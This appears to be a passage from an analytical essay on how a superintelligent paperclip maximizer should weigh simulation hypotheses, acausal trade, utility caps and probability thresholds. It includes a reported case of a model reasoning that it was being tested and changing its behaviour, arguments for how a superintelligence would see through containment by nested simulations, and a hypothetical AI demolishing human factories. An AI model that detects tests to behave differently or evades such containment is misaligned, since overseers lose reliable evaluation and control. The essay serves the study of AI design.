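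### If the simulators' physics is unlike ours

A simulated AI can't work out how powerful the simulators' computers are from the computers it sees around it. A machine that fully simulated those computers would have to be at least as powerful as they are, but Birch points out that the simulators could instead give the AI the experience of seeing a powerful computer, which may take very little computing. Lloyd's figures for simulating the whole universe don't help either, because they apply only to a complete simulation. The AI can infer that the base world is able to run at least one simulation like its own, but not that it could run a billion.

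The base world could therefore have fewer resources than the apparent one, or far more, and the AI can't settle its views about simulations and physics separately. Carlsmith considers someone who is 99% sure that simulations take as little computing power as physics suggests, and who gives one third of that 99% to being simulated. Even if they give the whole remaining 1% to being simulated in a world where this is false, they must be 97% sure that, if they are simulated, the simulators' world has computers like the ones they expected. That is a lot of confidence about a world they have never observed. But if the AI becomes less confident, some of its credence may move to base worlds that offer far more than the 10^53 paperclips it could make under known physics.

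Richer worlds may gain further credence because they can run more simulations. Bostrom's indifference principle covers how to divide credence among the minds in one world, but not how to compare worlds with different numbers of minds. Under the self-indication assumption, an agent should favor worlds in proportion to how many minds in its situation they contain. Under the self-sampling assumption, it should instead reason as if it were a random member of some group of observers in its world, so a world gets no advantage just for containing more observers.

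Suppose the AI's prior makes a richer world 10^20 times less probable than a base world with ordinary physics, but the richer world runs 10^30 times as many simulations of the AI's situation. Under the self-indication assumption, the richer world is then 10^10 times more probable, even before the AI considers how many paperclips it could make there. A prior meant to discount rich physics would then have to fall faster than both the number of simulated AIs and the stakes rise.

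Carlsmith thinks the self-indication assumption is the better of the two, but he is reluctant to apply it to the real world. It seems to make an agent certain that the universe is infinite if the agent starts with any credence in that possibility, and he doesn't know how to compare infinite worlds. Each additional mind could instead count for less than the one before, but he finds that implausible too. A designer who rejected the self-indication assumption would remove this advantage of richer worlds without having to build in a bias against strange physics.

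If there are infinitely many simulated minds and infinitely many unsimulated ones, the fraction that are simulated is undefined. Bostrom suggests measuring it by density. He would take the fraction inside a sphere around the computer that runs the simulation in the base world, and see what value it approaches as the sphere grows. Carlsmith says that density measures have problems of their own, and a base world with very different physics might not have a space in which a sphere can be defined.

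### Choosing for every copy at once

The AI may not need to know which copy it is. If the same program runs on a real computer and in a million simulations, and every copy receives the same input, every copy makes the same choice, so the AI is choosing for all of them at once. On this view, the program is running both inside and outside simulations, so the AI should ask to what degree it is simulated rather than whether it is. That degree is how much weight its simulated copies have compared with the others.

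Suppose one unsimulated AI can make 10^53 paperclips, while each of a million simulated copies can make a billion virtual paperclips before the simulators switch it off. Even if virtual paperclips count in full, the copies can make only 10^15 together. The AI should therefore choose whatever is best for the unsimulated copy.

An AI that does ask whether it is simulated reaches the same decision. It thinks there is about a one-in-a-million chance that it is the unsimulated copy, so the expected number of paperclips at stake is 10^47 outside the simulation and about 10^9 inside it. An AI can be 99.9999% sure that it is simulated and still act as if it were not. Its designers don't need a discount to protect it from this kind of simulation, though they might if simulators reward or punish it for what it does.

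Carlsmith discusses a related proposal by Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent follows the policy it would have committed to before considering which observer it might be. He finds the idea interesting but says it seems to leave open what the agent should *believe*. The agent also needs to know how many simulated copies there are, or how much weight they have, because a million copies and 10^50 copies could call for different choices.

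One could weigh copies by how simple their worlds are instead of counting them. The program for the video game *Minecraft* is probably more complicated than the laws of physics, and it includes signs in English that only make sense if people on Earth wrote the program. Such a world would presumably exist mostly inside simulations. Our universe seems to have simple laws that explain how its inhabitants arose, so it might exist mostly outside simulations. In that case, an AI here is simulated only to a low degree, and it should mainly care about the unsimulated universe. However, this depends on how to weigh possible worlds, which is unsettled. In an argument about the universal prior, Xu showed how a program that contains simulators could be shorter than one that computes our universe directly.

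### What would count as evidence

By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the AI's odds of being simulated by the probability of that observation if the AI is simulated, divided by its probability if the AI is not. In a perfect simulation the two probabilities are equal, so the odds stay the same whatever the AI observes. Carlsmith imagines one real planet and a billion simulated ones, where every government announces that its citizens are not simulated. The announcement is no evidence that it is true, because people on all the planets hear it. The AI would learn a great deal if it could establish that the stars are real, but it observes only starlight, which a simulation can also produce.

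If a simulation is imperfect, an AI can get some evidence about whether it is simulated. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one in favor of being simulated, then observes something that every unsimulated AI would see but only one simulated AI in a thousand would. The odds fall to a thousand to one. It would need a second, independent observation that is equally strong to reach even odds.

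Bostrom agrees that some observations would settle the matter, such as the simulators opening a window in front of us with a message saying that we are in a simulation. But he doubts that we would notice anything they wanted to hide, since they could prevent anomalies or edit the memories of anyone who saw one. If somebody reports a glitch, a better explanation is that they hallucinated or misremembered it, even if we *are* in a simulation.

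Bostrom is also unimpressed by proposed tests in physics. Beane and colleagues suggested looking for a pattern in high-energy cosmic rays that would appear if the simulators had divided space into a grid. Bostrom objects that a uniform grid over the whole observable universe would waste an enormous amount of computing, and that even human physicists have better methods. Ringel and Kovrizhin argued that classical computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. Some journalists reported this as proof that we aren't simulated, but the simulators could use quantum computers or just produce convincing results whenever somebody runs the experiment.

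Indirect evidence seems more promising. Bostrom says that if our civilization came close to technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, we should think it less likely that nearly all civilizations die out before reaching it. His other two alternatives, one of which is that we are simulated, would then become more likely. A superintelligence that was close to that stage would have such evidence, though it might itself be one of the dangers.

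The AI could also try to run detailed simulations of conscious minds. Some simulators might forbid this or lack the computing power for it, so success would be evidence against being in one of their simulations. But Harris notes that it wouldn't be evidence against being simulated by someone who allows further simulations. Without a reason to expect one sort of simulator more than the other, the AI would learn little about whether it is simulated at all.

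Human developers have far less computing power than Bostrom's simulators, so an AI may find their simulations easier to detect. Some researchers have proposed training an AI in a small simulation, releasing it into a larger one, and repeating this until it can no longer be sure that it has reached the real world. It might then hesitate to seize power, in case its makers are still watching. This plan relies on the AI *not* discounting simulation hypotheses. If Anyone Builds It's *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence would see through it for several reasons:

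- The real world is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run.
- The real world responds in complicated ways to what a superintelligence does. If the AI makes a brilliant trade on the stock market, human traders might make a billion trades in response over the next day. Developers could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that show human intelligence reacting to a superhuman move.
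- The laws of physics are simple and look like the laws of a complete world, while a training environment looks like a video game with an AI added to it.

Developers could try to tamper with the AI's mind so that it remembers checks it never made, such as factoring a huge number with a vast amount of computing power. But the developers would have to fake every such check, including ones they hadn't thought of, and keep all the AI's later reasoning consistent with the false results. This seems very hard to do to an AI smarter than they are.

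None of these reasons rules out simulators with far more computing power than humans have. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that a superintelligence might wonder about beings outside the physical universe, but says the superintelligence would have no particular reason to think those beings care how it treats us.

### Suspecting a test

Present AI systems already sometimes suspect that their surroundings are artificial, but in a much more limited way. If Anyone Builds It cites OpenAI's report on its 2025 model GPT-5. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the model "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested" and changed its approach depending on the kind of test. This shows that a model can act on such a suspicion, but not how often the suspicion is correct.

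An AI agent doesn't need a theory about other worlds to suspect that it is being tested, because developers do run tests and often leave clues in them. If one in ten tasks of a certain kind is a test, the odds of a test start at one to nine. If an obviously invented company name is nine times as common in tests as in real work, seeing one makes the odds even. These numbers are made up, but developers could measure the real ones, whereas nobody can count simulated universes.

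The suspicion also changes almost none of the model's other beliefs. A model in a test is still on Earth, running on an ordinary computer under ordinary physics, and its actions can still affect people outside the test. A designer could therefore make an AI ignore the possibility that the universe is simulated without changing how it responds to tests. Such an AI could still mistake a company's real computer network for part of an exercise and damage it.

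## Goals that give no weight to other worlds

An AI can correctly estimate how likely it is to be simulated and still act as though it isn't, if it wants nothing that a simulated AI could get. Designers who take this approach build the discount into the AI's goals without changing its credences.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer assigns a probability of 0.5 to being simulated. It can expand, turning all the matter within reach into paperclips, or hold back and leave the galaxies alone. If it is unsimulated, expanding yields 10^53 paperclips and holding back yields none. If it is simulated, its simulators live in a world with richer physics. They will switch it off as soon as it starts to expand but reward it with 10^60 paperclips for holding back. An AI that wants paperclips anywhere values expanding at 0.5 × 10^53 = 5 × 10^52 paperclips and holding back at 0.5 × 10^60 = 5 × 10^59, so it holds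 back.

The table shows what the superintelligence does if it has other goals. The simulators can reward it with virtual paperclips inside the simulation or with steel ones in the base world.

| What the AI values | Paid in virtual paperclips | Paid in steel in the base world |
|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | Holds back | Holds back |
| Only paperclips that its own machines make | Expands | Expands |
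| Only paperclips in the base world | Expands | Holds back |
| Virtual paperclips at a thousandth of the value of steel ones | Holds back | Holds back |
| All paperclips, with an upper limit on utility | Holds back | Holds back |
| The share of possible paperclips that exist | Expands | Expands |

### Only its own paperclips

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer might value only paperclips it has caused to exist. Taken literally, this goal still lets simulators influence the AI, because by holding back it causes them to make paperclips as a reward. To ignore that reward, it must value only the paperclips its own machines make. Even then, the simulators could give it iron and energy to make paperclips itself, which makes holding back worth 5 × 10^59 again.

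Such a goal also gives the AI a reason to push others aside. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Acausal trade barriers* worries that an AI that values its own contribution might use its own subagents to replace everyone else who makes what it wants. If human factories were about to make a trillion paperclips, the AI could demolish the factories, make the trillion paperclips itself and count all of them as a gain.

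### Only the base world

Let q be the AI's credence that it is simulated. Let B(*a*) be the number of paperclips in the base world if it does *a* while unsimulated, and D(*a*) the number there if it does *a* while simulated. If it values only paperclips in the base world, then

EU(*a*) = (1 − q) × B(*a*) + q × D(*a*)

If nothing the AI does while simulated affects the base world, D is the same for every act. Adding the same amount to every option's value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, 1 − q, doesn't change which option is best. So the AI chooses whatever makes B(*a*) largest, whether q is 0.5 or 0.999999. If q is exactly 1, all acts are equally good and the goal gives no guidance.

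The AI therefore expands when the simulators offer it virtual paperclips, however many they offer. But the simulators can act in the base world. If they promise 10^60 steel paperclips there in return for holding back, D is 10^60 larger when the AI holds back, so it does. It might even stop its own program to save the simulators electricity, if it thought they would use the electricity to make paperclips.

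Designers could close this gap by assigning zero utility to every outcome in which the AI is simulated, including whatever happens in the base world. The AI would then expand in all these cases. If it was simulated, it would miss out on a reward that an ordinary paperclip maximizer would have wanted but that it does not value.

A milder version is to count virtual paperclips at a fraction of the value of steel ones. At one thousandth, the virtual reward is still worth 5 × 10^56, ten thousand times as much as expanding. The AI expands only if the fraction is below one ten-millionth, and the simulators can defeat that by offering 10^70 virtual paperclips, so a fixed fraction fails for the same reason as a fixed low credence.

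### Limits and shares

An upper limit on utility stops the stake from growing. Suppose the utility of *n* paperclips is

U(*n*) = *n* / (*n* + 10^53)

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. Expanding gives the AI an even chance of a utility of 0.5, for an expected utility of 0.25. Holding back gives it an even chance of a utility very close to 1, for an expected utility of about 0.5. It therefore holds back.

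The limit does protect the AI from Pascal's mugger. A mugger whom it believes with a probability of 10^-50 can never offer it more than 10^-50 in expected utility. But a simulator with a credence of one half doesn't need an enormous stake. Making the AI easier to satisfy helps only slightly. If 10^53 paperclips already gave it a utility of 0.9, it would still hold back whenever its credence in these simulators was above about 0.47. (Being easy to satisfy also makes an AI easier to deter.)

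It also matters which paperclips the AI counts. If it counts every paperclip in existence and believes that 10^100 exist elsewhere, another 10^53 add only about 10^-94 to its utility. In a world with no other paperclips, the same 10^53 would add 0.5. So even at a credence of 10^-90, the hypothesis that there are no other paperclips determines what the AI does, although the AI is almost certain that they exist.

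Bostrom found a related problem with goals that refer to a fraction. His example is an AI that values the fraction of Hubble volumes, regions about the size of our observable universe, that contain a certain object. If only one Hubble volume in 10^200 contains a superintelligence, all the superintelligences together can change that fraction by at most 10^-200, so the AI would have almost no reason to try to change it.

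A designer could instead have the AI value the number of paperclips in its world as a share of the number possible there. If the AI is not in a simulation, expanding gives it a share of 1, so the expected share from expanding is 0.5. If the base world has room for 10^128 paperclips, the simulators' reward is a share of only 10^-68, and the AI expands. Richer physics no longer increases the value at stake, because it increases what is possible along with what the AI gets. The simulators would have to fill their whole world with paperclips to make the two options equal.

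But this goal greatly inflates the importance of tiny worlds. A simulation might last an hour and consist of one room with enough wire for a hundred paperclips. Making those hundred paperclips would achieve a share of 1, the same as filling every reachable galaxy. An AI with a credence of 0.5 that it was in such a room would spend the hour making paperclips, even if the delay meant losing 99% of the reachable galaxies if it was not in a simulation.

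### Caring more about some worlds

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four accounts of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
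- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one.

Dai's main difficulty with all four accounts is that any choice of prior is arbitrary. A prior should represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. A complexity prior, for example, depends on the choice of programming language. He leans toward the last account because people are more willing to accept arbitrary values than arbitrary beliefs.

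On this account, a designer can discount simulations by making the AI care less about them. With the reward at 10^60, the AI expands if it cares about simulated worlds less than a ten-millionth as much as unsimulated ones. If it instead cares half as much about a world for each extra bit in that world's description, it expands only if the simulators' world takes at least 24 more bits to describe than the apparent one, and nothing guarantees that it does. If the AI's credence of 0.5 already came from a complexity prior, reducing its concern in this way would also penalize complexity twice.

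Whether the discount is in the AI's prior or in its goal makes little difference to what it does. Expected utility multiplies probability by utility, so cutting a world's probability by a factor of a million relative to the others leads to the same choice as cutting its utilities by a factor of a million. This remains true as the AI learns, because Bayes' rule multiplies the weights by the same likelihoods in both cases. The AI with the altered goal makes better predictions, which its designers can use, but strange worlds have no more influence on its choices.

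If an AI's goals give no weight to some worlds, it is hard to infer its credences from its choices. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) considers defining a probability by which bets someone would accept. Money is a poor prize for bets on hyperinflation, since ten dollars won't buy much if it happens. He tries a prize with a more stable value, a happy planet that appears somewhere far away. But for the question "Am I in a simulation?", it matters whether the planet appears inside the simulation or outside it. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.5 that it is simulated, but values only base-world paperclips. It would give up nothing for a virtual paperclip that it receives only if it is simulated, so anyone who judged by its bets would think it was certain that it wasn't simulated. Matolcsi concludes that for questions like this one, we should ask what to do instead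 of asking for a probability.

One commenter on Dai's post asks why, if the weights are a matter of taste, he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything happens to go his way. One reply is that he doesn't actually care only about those worlds, and that he could equally well "improve" his utility function by assigning infinite utility to everything. Another is to ask whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if he had proof that all possible worlds are real. If he wouldn't, he may already care more about simple worlds. This is a reasonable answer for a person who finds he has such concerns, but it gives less guidance to a designer, who has to choose an AI's concerns and could choose almost any.

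### Armstrong's barrier to trade

Armstrong looked for a way to remove only what an AI gains from acausal trade. His example in *Acausal trade barriers* resembles the earlier bargain over paperclips and staples, but its two AIs, Clippy and Stapley, reason identically. Each can make either one of the items it wants or ten of the items the other wants, so both cooperate and each gets ten.

Now suppose a random event X switches Clippy on. X is almost certain to happen, but there is a tiny chance that it won't and that Clippy will never run. If *p* is the number of paperclips, Armstrong replaces Clippy's utility with

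*p*′ = *p* − E(*p* | ¬X)

where the second term is the number of paperclips to expect if X doesn't happen. He changes Stapley's utility in the same way, using the event that switches Stapley on.

If both AIs cooperate, there are ten paperclips. But Stapley can't tell whether Clippy was switched on, so it would have made them even if Clippy had been off. Clippy's new utility is therefore 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that wouldn't otherwise exist, so its new utility is 1 − 0 = 1. The same holds for Stapley, so both defect.

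The subtraction also removes Clippy's motive for taking over factories. Their trillion paperclips would exist without Clippy, so it gains nothing by making them itself. Another commenter objects that the barrier still depends on defining which AI counts as Clippy, since somebody has to specify the event that switches it on. This seems a smaller problem than defining what an AI has caused, because the event could be an electrical fault that stops a particular button from working.

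The barrier works only if the other side can't find out whether X happened. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, says it works against a copy of the AI in the next universe but fails against a copy in the next room, because the AI and that copy will interact after making their decisions. Presumably that copy could then see whether the AI was switched on and make some of what it offers in the trade depend on that.

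Simulators are in an even better position because, if the AI is simulated, X happens inside their simulation, where they can observe it. They can make 10^60 paperclips if the AI is switched on and holds back, and none if it never runs. E(*p* | ¬X) is then zero, the barrier subtracts nothing, and holding back is again worth 5 × 10^59. An unsimulated AI that can't rule out being simulated will also hold back, so simulators can influence it without any causal contact.

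Armstrong accepted that every solution has a drawback, because an AI that refuses to act as though it were simulated loses something if it is. He next proposed writing known physics into the goal. The AI would value human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws, lasts for trillions of years and limits how fast information can travel. A simulation detailed enough to meet these conditions would count as real, which Armstrong thought was right because the people in it would matter morally.

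A strict version of this goal makes the AI helpless in any other world. If a voice spoke to it from every electron in the universe, it would act as though this were a quantum fluke, because it could achieve something it valued only if that were true. Armstrong therefore suggested multiplying utility by a number *r* that is close to 1 for realistic worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones. He also wanted utility to have an upper limit that the AI could approach fairly easily.

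These two measures work much better together than either does alone. Suppose 10^53 paperclips give the AI a utility of 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, and *r* is 10^-10 in the simulators' world. Expanding is then worth 0.45, while holding back is worth at most 5 × 10^-11, however many paperclips the simulators offer. The AI would still hold back if it saw evidence that favored these simulators by about nine billion to one, or 33 bits.

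The AI must not be able to alter *r*, though. If *r* depended on how closely the whole future followed known physics, an AI that discovered how to create new universes might refuse to create any, because that would lower the value of every paperclip it had already made.

### Impatience

Making an AI value things less the later they come, which might seem a simple way to limit its ambitions, also lets simulators secure its cooperation with a smaller reward. At a discount rate of one percent a year, 10^53 paperclips made 100,000 years from now are together worth about 10^-379 of a paperclip made today. An AI with a credence of 0.5 that it was simulated would give up everything it could make after that date for one paperclip now.

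This assumes that the AI always discounts from the present moment. If it discounts from a fixed date instead, it becomes obsessed with the possibility that it exists early in time, as Bostrom warned. Anything it made close to the big bang would be worth about 10^60,000,000 times as much, and no sensible prior makes the hypothesis that it exists then improbable enough to compensate.

An AI could exist that early because it is in a simulation, but Bostrom lists other possibilities. It might have formed by chance out of primordial goo, or time might have a surprising measure. The AI might also find a way to trade with AIs that existed in very early cosmic epochs. Acting on these hypotheses could look extreme or bizarre to anyone with an ordinary view of the world. So a discount meant to make the AI less interested in remote possibilities would make it more interested in them.

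Bostrom suggests a discount that levels off, so that very early times don't get unlimited weight. If no time got more than a hundred times the weight of the present, a hypothesis with a credence of 10^-50 would still have almost no effect on the AI.

### When the goal no longer fits the world

An AI that values only the base world has a good reason to keep that goal if it judges the future by its current goal, because valuing virtual paperclips would lead it to sacrifice steel ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) contrasts such agents with "hedonistic" ones, which judge the future by whatever goal they will have then. A hedonistic AI could adopt a goal that made the simulators' offer look better, and then judge the offer by that goal.

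Even an AI that wants to keep its goal may find that the goal no longer makes sense. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, as defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects. Before it can plan, it has to work out what its goal means in the new theory. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

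An agent that cares only about its own perceptions avoids the crisis, since those stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want the agent to change the world, and its perceptions are only a proxy for that. To prevent the agent from deluding itself with false observations, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead defines utility in terms of a model of the environment that the agent learns from its observations and actions. But the model doesn't exist when the designers write the goal, so they have to describe the objects they care about and rely on the learned model containing something that matches. A description of bent steel wire would probably match something, but it is less certain that "a world that nobody is simulating" would.

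De Blanc proposes translating the goal automatically. A function φ maps each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one, and the new state's value is the average value of the old states under that distribution. A second function translates in the other direction. A program adjusts both functions until each model can be used to reproduce, as accurately as possible, the other's predictions about the agent's observations and the results of its actions.

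He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with those of the old one, and divided the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. The translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

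De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computing for large ones.

A method like this could undo a goal that was meant to ignore simulations. Suppose the AI starts with a model that contains only one world, and values the paperclips in it. It then learns that a computer in another world is producing everything it sees. The part of the new model that behaves most like the old world is the simulation, so the method would probably translate "paperclips" as virtual paperclips. The AI would then care about the simulation, even though its designers wanted it to care about the base world.

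Other discounts can also fail. If every world is simulated in some further world, there is no base world, so a goal that counts only the base world gives all acts the same utility. Armstrong's barrier needs some chance that X doesn't happen, so E(*p* | ¬X) is undefined if the AI's new physics implies that X was inevitable. A goal that required the physics of Lord Kelvin's day would give no value to anything in our universe, because atoms here can be radioactive. With Armstrong's *r*, the AI would recover from the same mistake. Once it was sure that atoms decay, every world it still believed in would have a low *r*, and multiplying all their utilities by the same low number wouldn't change its choices.

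An AI can also be uncertain how its goal will translate into a new worldview, and large rewards in other worlds can then influence its choice again. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that "paperclip" will turn out to include virtual ones. The simulators' virtual reward is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 10^60 = 5 × 10^57 paperclips, far more than expanding. With utility capped at 1, the same 1% chance is worth at most 0.005. The cap applies whatever the utility function turns out to count, so it survives a change of worldview better than a goal that depends on the meaning of "paperclip" or "base world".

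## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A cap on utility limits how much an improbable outcome can matter to an AI, but the AI still has to weigh every such outcome it can think of. Its designers could instead leave its goals and credences unchanged and have it ignore any hypothesis whose probability is below some threshold, however high the stakes. It would then refuse to pay Pascal's mugger. It would also avoid the infinite sums in de Blanc's theorem, because only finitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability above the threshold.

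The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in the eighteenth century, in response to a coin-tossing game whose expected prize is infinite. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) collects several thresholds proposed since. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at ages 47 and 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is less than the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. Monton argues that we ought to ignore probabilities this small, though people can reasonably differ about the exact threshold. Nicholas Smith argues only that we may ignore very small probabilities, not that we must.

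In the earlier table of strange worlds, the AI had a credence of 10^-10 in faster-than-light probes and at most 10^-20 in everything stranger. With Buffon's threshold, it ignores all these possibilities. With Monton's, it still considers the faster-than-light probes, but they were worth too little to change its decision. Either way, it makes its 10^53 paperclips at home. The choice of threshold matters more for the estimate based on how often scientific arguments fail, which gave the AI a one-in-a-million chance of being able to make at least 10^65 paperclips. The AI would ignore that chance with Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, but with Monton's it would sacrifice the apparent world for it.

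Smith's proposal may not help here. Wilkinson (2022) points out in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that the proposal has two readings. On the reading Smith prefers, an agent facing finitely many possible outcomes sets its threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome, so it ignores none of them. The table has only six rows, so the simulators in the last row would still determine what the AI does.

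### Outcomes, states and tails

The simplest rule applies the threshold to outcomes. If *t* is the threshold, the value of an act is

EU*ₜ* = Σ p(*o*) × U(*o*) / Σ p(*o*)

where both sums run over only those outcomes *o* whose probability p(*o*) is at least *t*. Dividing by the second sum makes the remaining probabilities add up to one.

An AI with this rule doesn't care whether it presses a button that has one chance in 10^20 of creating a new universe full of paperclips and otherwise does nothing. Its designers could let it use small probabilities to break ties, and it would then press the button. But Kosonen shows that an AI with this tie-breaker can still choose the worse of two plans. Suppose the threshold is 3%. One plan makes 10 paperclips with probability 0.5, 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise none. A second plan does the same, except that in a further 1% of cases it makes 100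 paperclips instead of 10. The second plan is never worse and sometimes better. But the AI ignores the chance of 100 paperclips in both plans and rescales the remaining probabilities. The first plan is then worth 0.5/0.99 × 10 = 5.05 paperclips and the second 0.49/0.98 × 10 = 5, so the AI chooses the first.

The AI could instead ignore improbable *states* of the world, such as particular laws of physics. It would then choose the better plan, because the two plans differ only in a state it ignores and the tie-break favors the second plan. But it has to decide which possibilities count as one state. A natural answer is to merge two possibilities if each available act does equally well in both. The table adapts an example from Kosonen in which the threshold is 2% and the entries are numbers of paperclips.

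| Act | First rich world (1%) | Second rich world (1%) | Known physics (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rich physics | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Stay at home | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hedge | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

If the AI compares betting with staying at home, the rich worlds merge into one state with a probability of 2%. The AI counts that state, and betting wins by 20 paperclips to 10. If it compares staying at home with hedging, the first rich world is a separate state with a probability of 1%. The AI ignores it, and staying at home wins by 10 to 1. If it compares hedging with betting, both rich worlds are separate states, so the AI ignores them both and hedging wins by 1 to 0. It therefore prefers betting to staying at home, staying at home to hedging, and hedging to betting.

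Comparing all three acts at once removes the circle, because the AI then ignores both rich worlds and stays at home. But if hedging is unavailable, the AI bets on rich physics. Its choice between staying at home and betting therefore depends on whether it could hedge, even though it wouldn't choose to.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a better version, called tail discounting. The agent lists an act's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends of the list, except to break ties. An outcome counts only if the probability of doing at least that well and the probability of doing at most that well are both at least *t*. The agent then calculates the expected value of the outcomes that count. Kosonen shows that this rule gives sensible answers in the cases where the outcome and state rules prefer a plan that is plainly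 worse.

### How finely to divide strange physics

Suppose an AI with Buffon's threshold assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the laws of physics allow about 10^65 paperclips. That is ten times the threshold. But a physicist might list a million forms those laws could take, each with a probability of one in a billion. If the AI applies its threshold to each item on that list, it ignores them all, even though their combined probability is still one in a thousand.

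Merging possibilities of equal value helps only if the values are exactly equal. If one set of physical laws allows 10^65 paperclips, the next allows 10^65 + 1, and so on, a paperclip maximizer has to count each as a different outcome. The table shows what happens in each case.

| Rule | One hypothesis at 1/1,000 | A million variants, equal payoffs | A million variants, slightly different payoffs |
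|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on each variant | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Threshold on outcomes or states, merged by value | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Tail discounting | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Tail discounting works because it uses the total probability of getting *at least* a certain amount. In the last column, the probability of getting at least the smallest of the million payoffs is one in a thousand. The AI trims a probability of one in ten thousand from the top of the distribution, which removes the best 100,000 variants, and still counts the other 900,000.

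The same problem arises in the apparent world. An AI won't know exactly how many paperclips it can make under known physics, so each exact number may have a probability far below the threshold. An AI that ignored all of them would have no basis for choosing what to do. Kosonen considers lowering the threshold until some outcome is probable enough, but this fails if the outcomes form a continuum, because each one then has zero probability, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting any particular point on a board even though it will hit one.

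A designer should therefore prefer tail discounting, but an AI that uses it ignores less than it would under the other rules. When the same act would be rewarded under many hypotheses, their combined probability can exceed the threshold even if each is negligible alone, and the AI then has to take them into account.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for a ticket that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. But after 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and will almost certainly die that night.

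The argument doesn't assume that anyone should maximize expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of these features:

- It is reckless: for any payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some larger finite payoff with that probability is better than the original payoff for certain.
- It is timid: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
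- It is non-transitive: A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight loss of probability. A finite number of slight losses can reduce the probability from one to any positive number, and transitivity then makes the last gamble in the sequence better than the first. Someone can avoid this conclusion by rejecting transitivity, but may then have no best gamble to choose when all of them are available.

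An agent with a threshold is timid. With Buffon's threshold, it accepts the first 9,205 of the devil's offers, which leaves it with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the night, and then refuses the next one, although the terms are the same. Kosonen raises the general problem that no threshold rules out all the objectionable gambles without also ruling out acceptable ones. Even with Monton's threshold, an agent with no upper limit on utility would give up any certain payoff for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough one. A vague threshold would make the last refusal look less arbitrary, but the agent would still have accepted thousands of offers before it.

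Timidity has other problems. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives if a raffle draws the golden ticket, which has a probability of 0.1. An engineer offers to change the machine so that, if the ticket is drawn, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 otherwise. The change almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst loses one. The engineer then offers to multiply the larger number by ten again, with one fewer life saved in the same 1% of cases. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10^1003 people with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. If every change was an improvement, the final machine is better than the original, even though it has given up a hundredth of the original probability of saving anyone. Rejecting that conclusion means holding that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

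Timidity can also make an agent's choices depend on places it can't affect. Suppose an AI with Buffon's threshold chooses between a 99-in-a-million chance of making a trillion paperclips and a 2-in-a-million chance of making one. Considered alone, both chances fall below the threshold, and the tie-break favors the trillion. Now suppose a distant galaxy contains one paperclip, whatever the AI does, in exactly those cases where the bigger gamble would succeed. If the AI takes the smaller gamble, the probability that at least one paperclip exists is 101 in a million, which is above the threshold. If it takes the bigger gamble, that probability is only 99 in a million, so it ignores the trillion. It therefore chooses the 2-in-a-million chance of making one paperclip.

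This problem is especially serious for an AI that cares about other universes. It might need to know what they contain before deciding what to do in its own, even if its actions didn't affect them.

### A bet on unlikely physics

Wilkinson uses an example about strange physics to defend fanaticism, which is nearly the same as what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. A donor can give $2,000 to a bednet charity, where it will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers might run happy minds forever.

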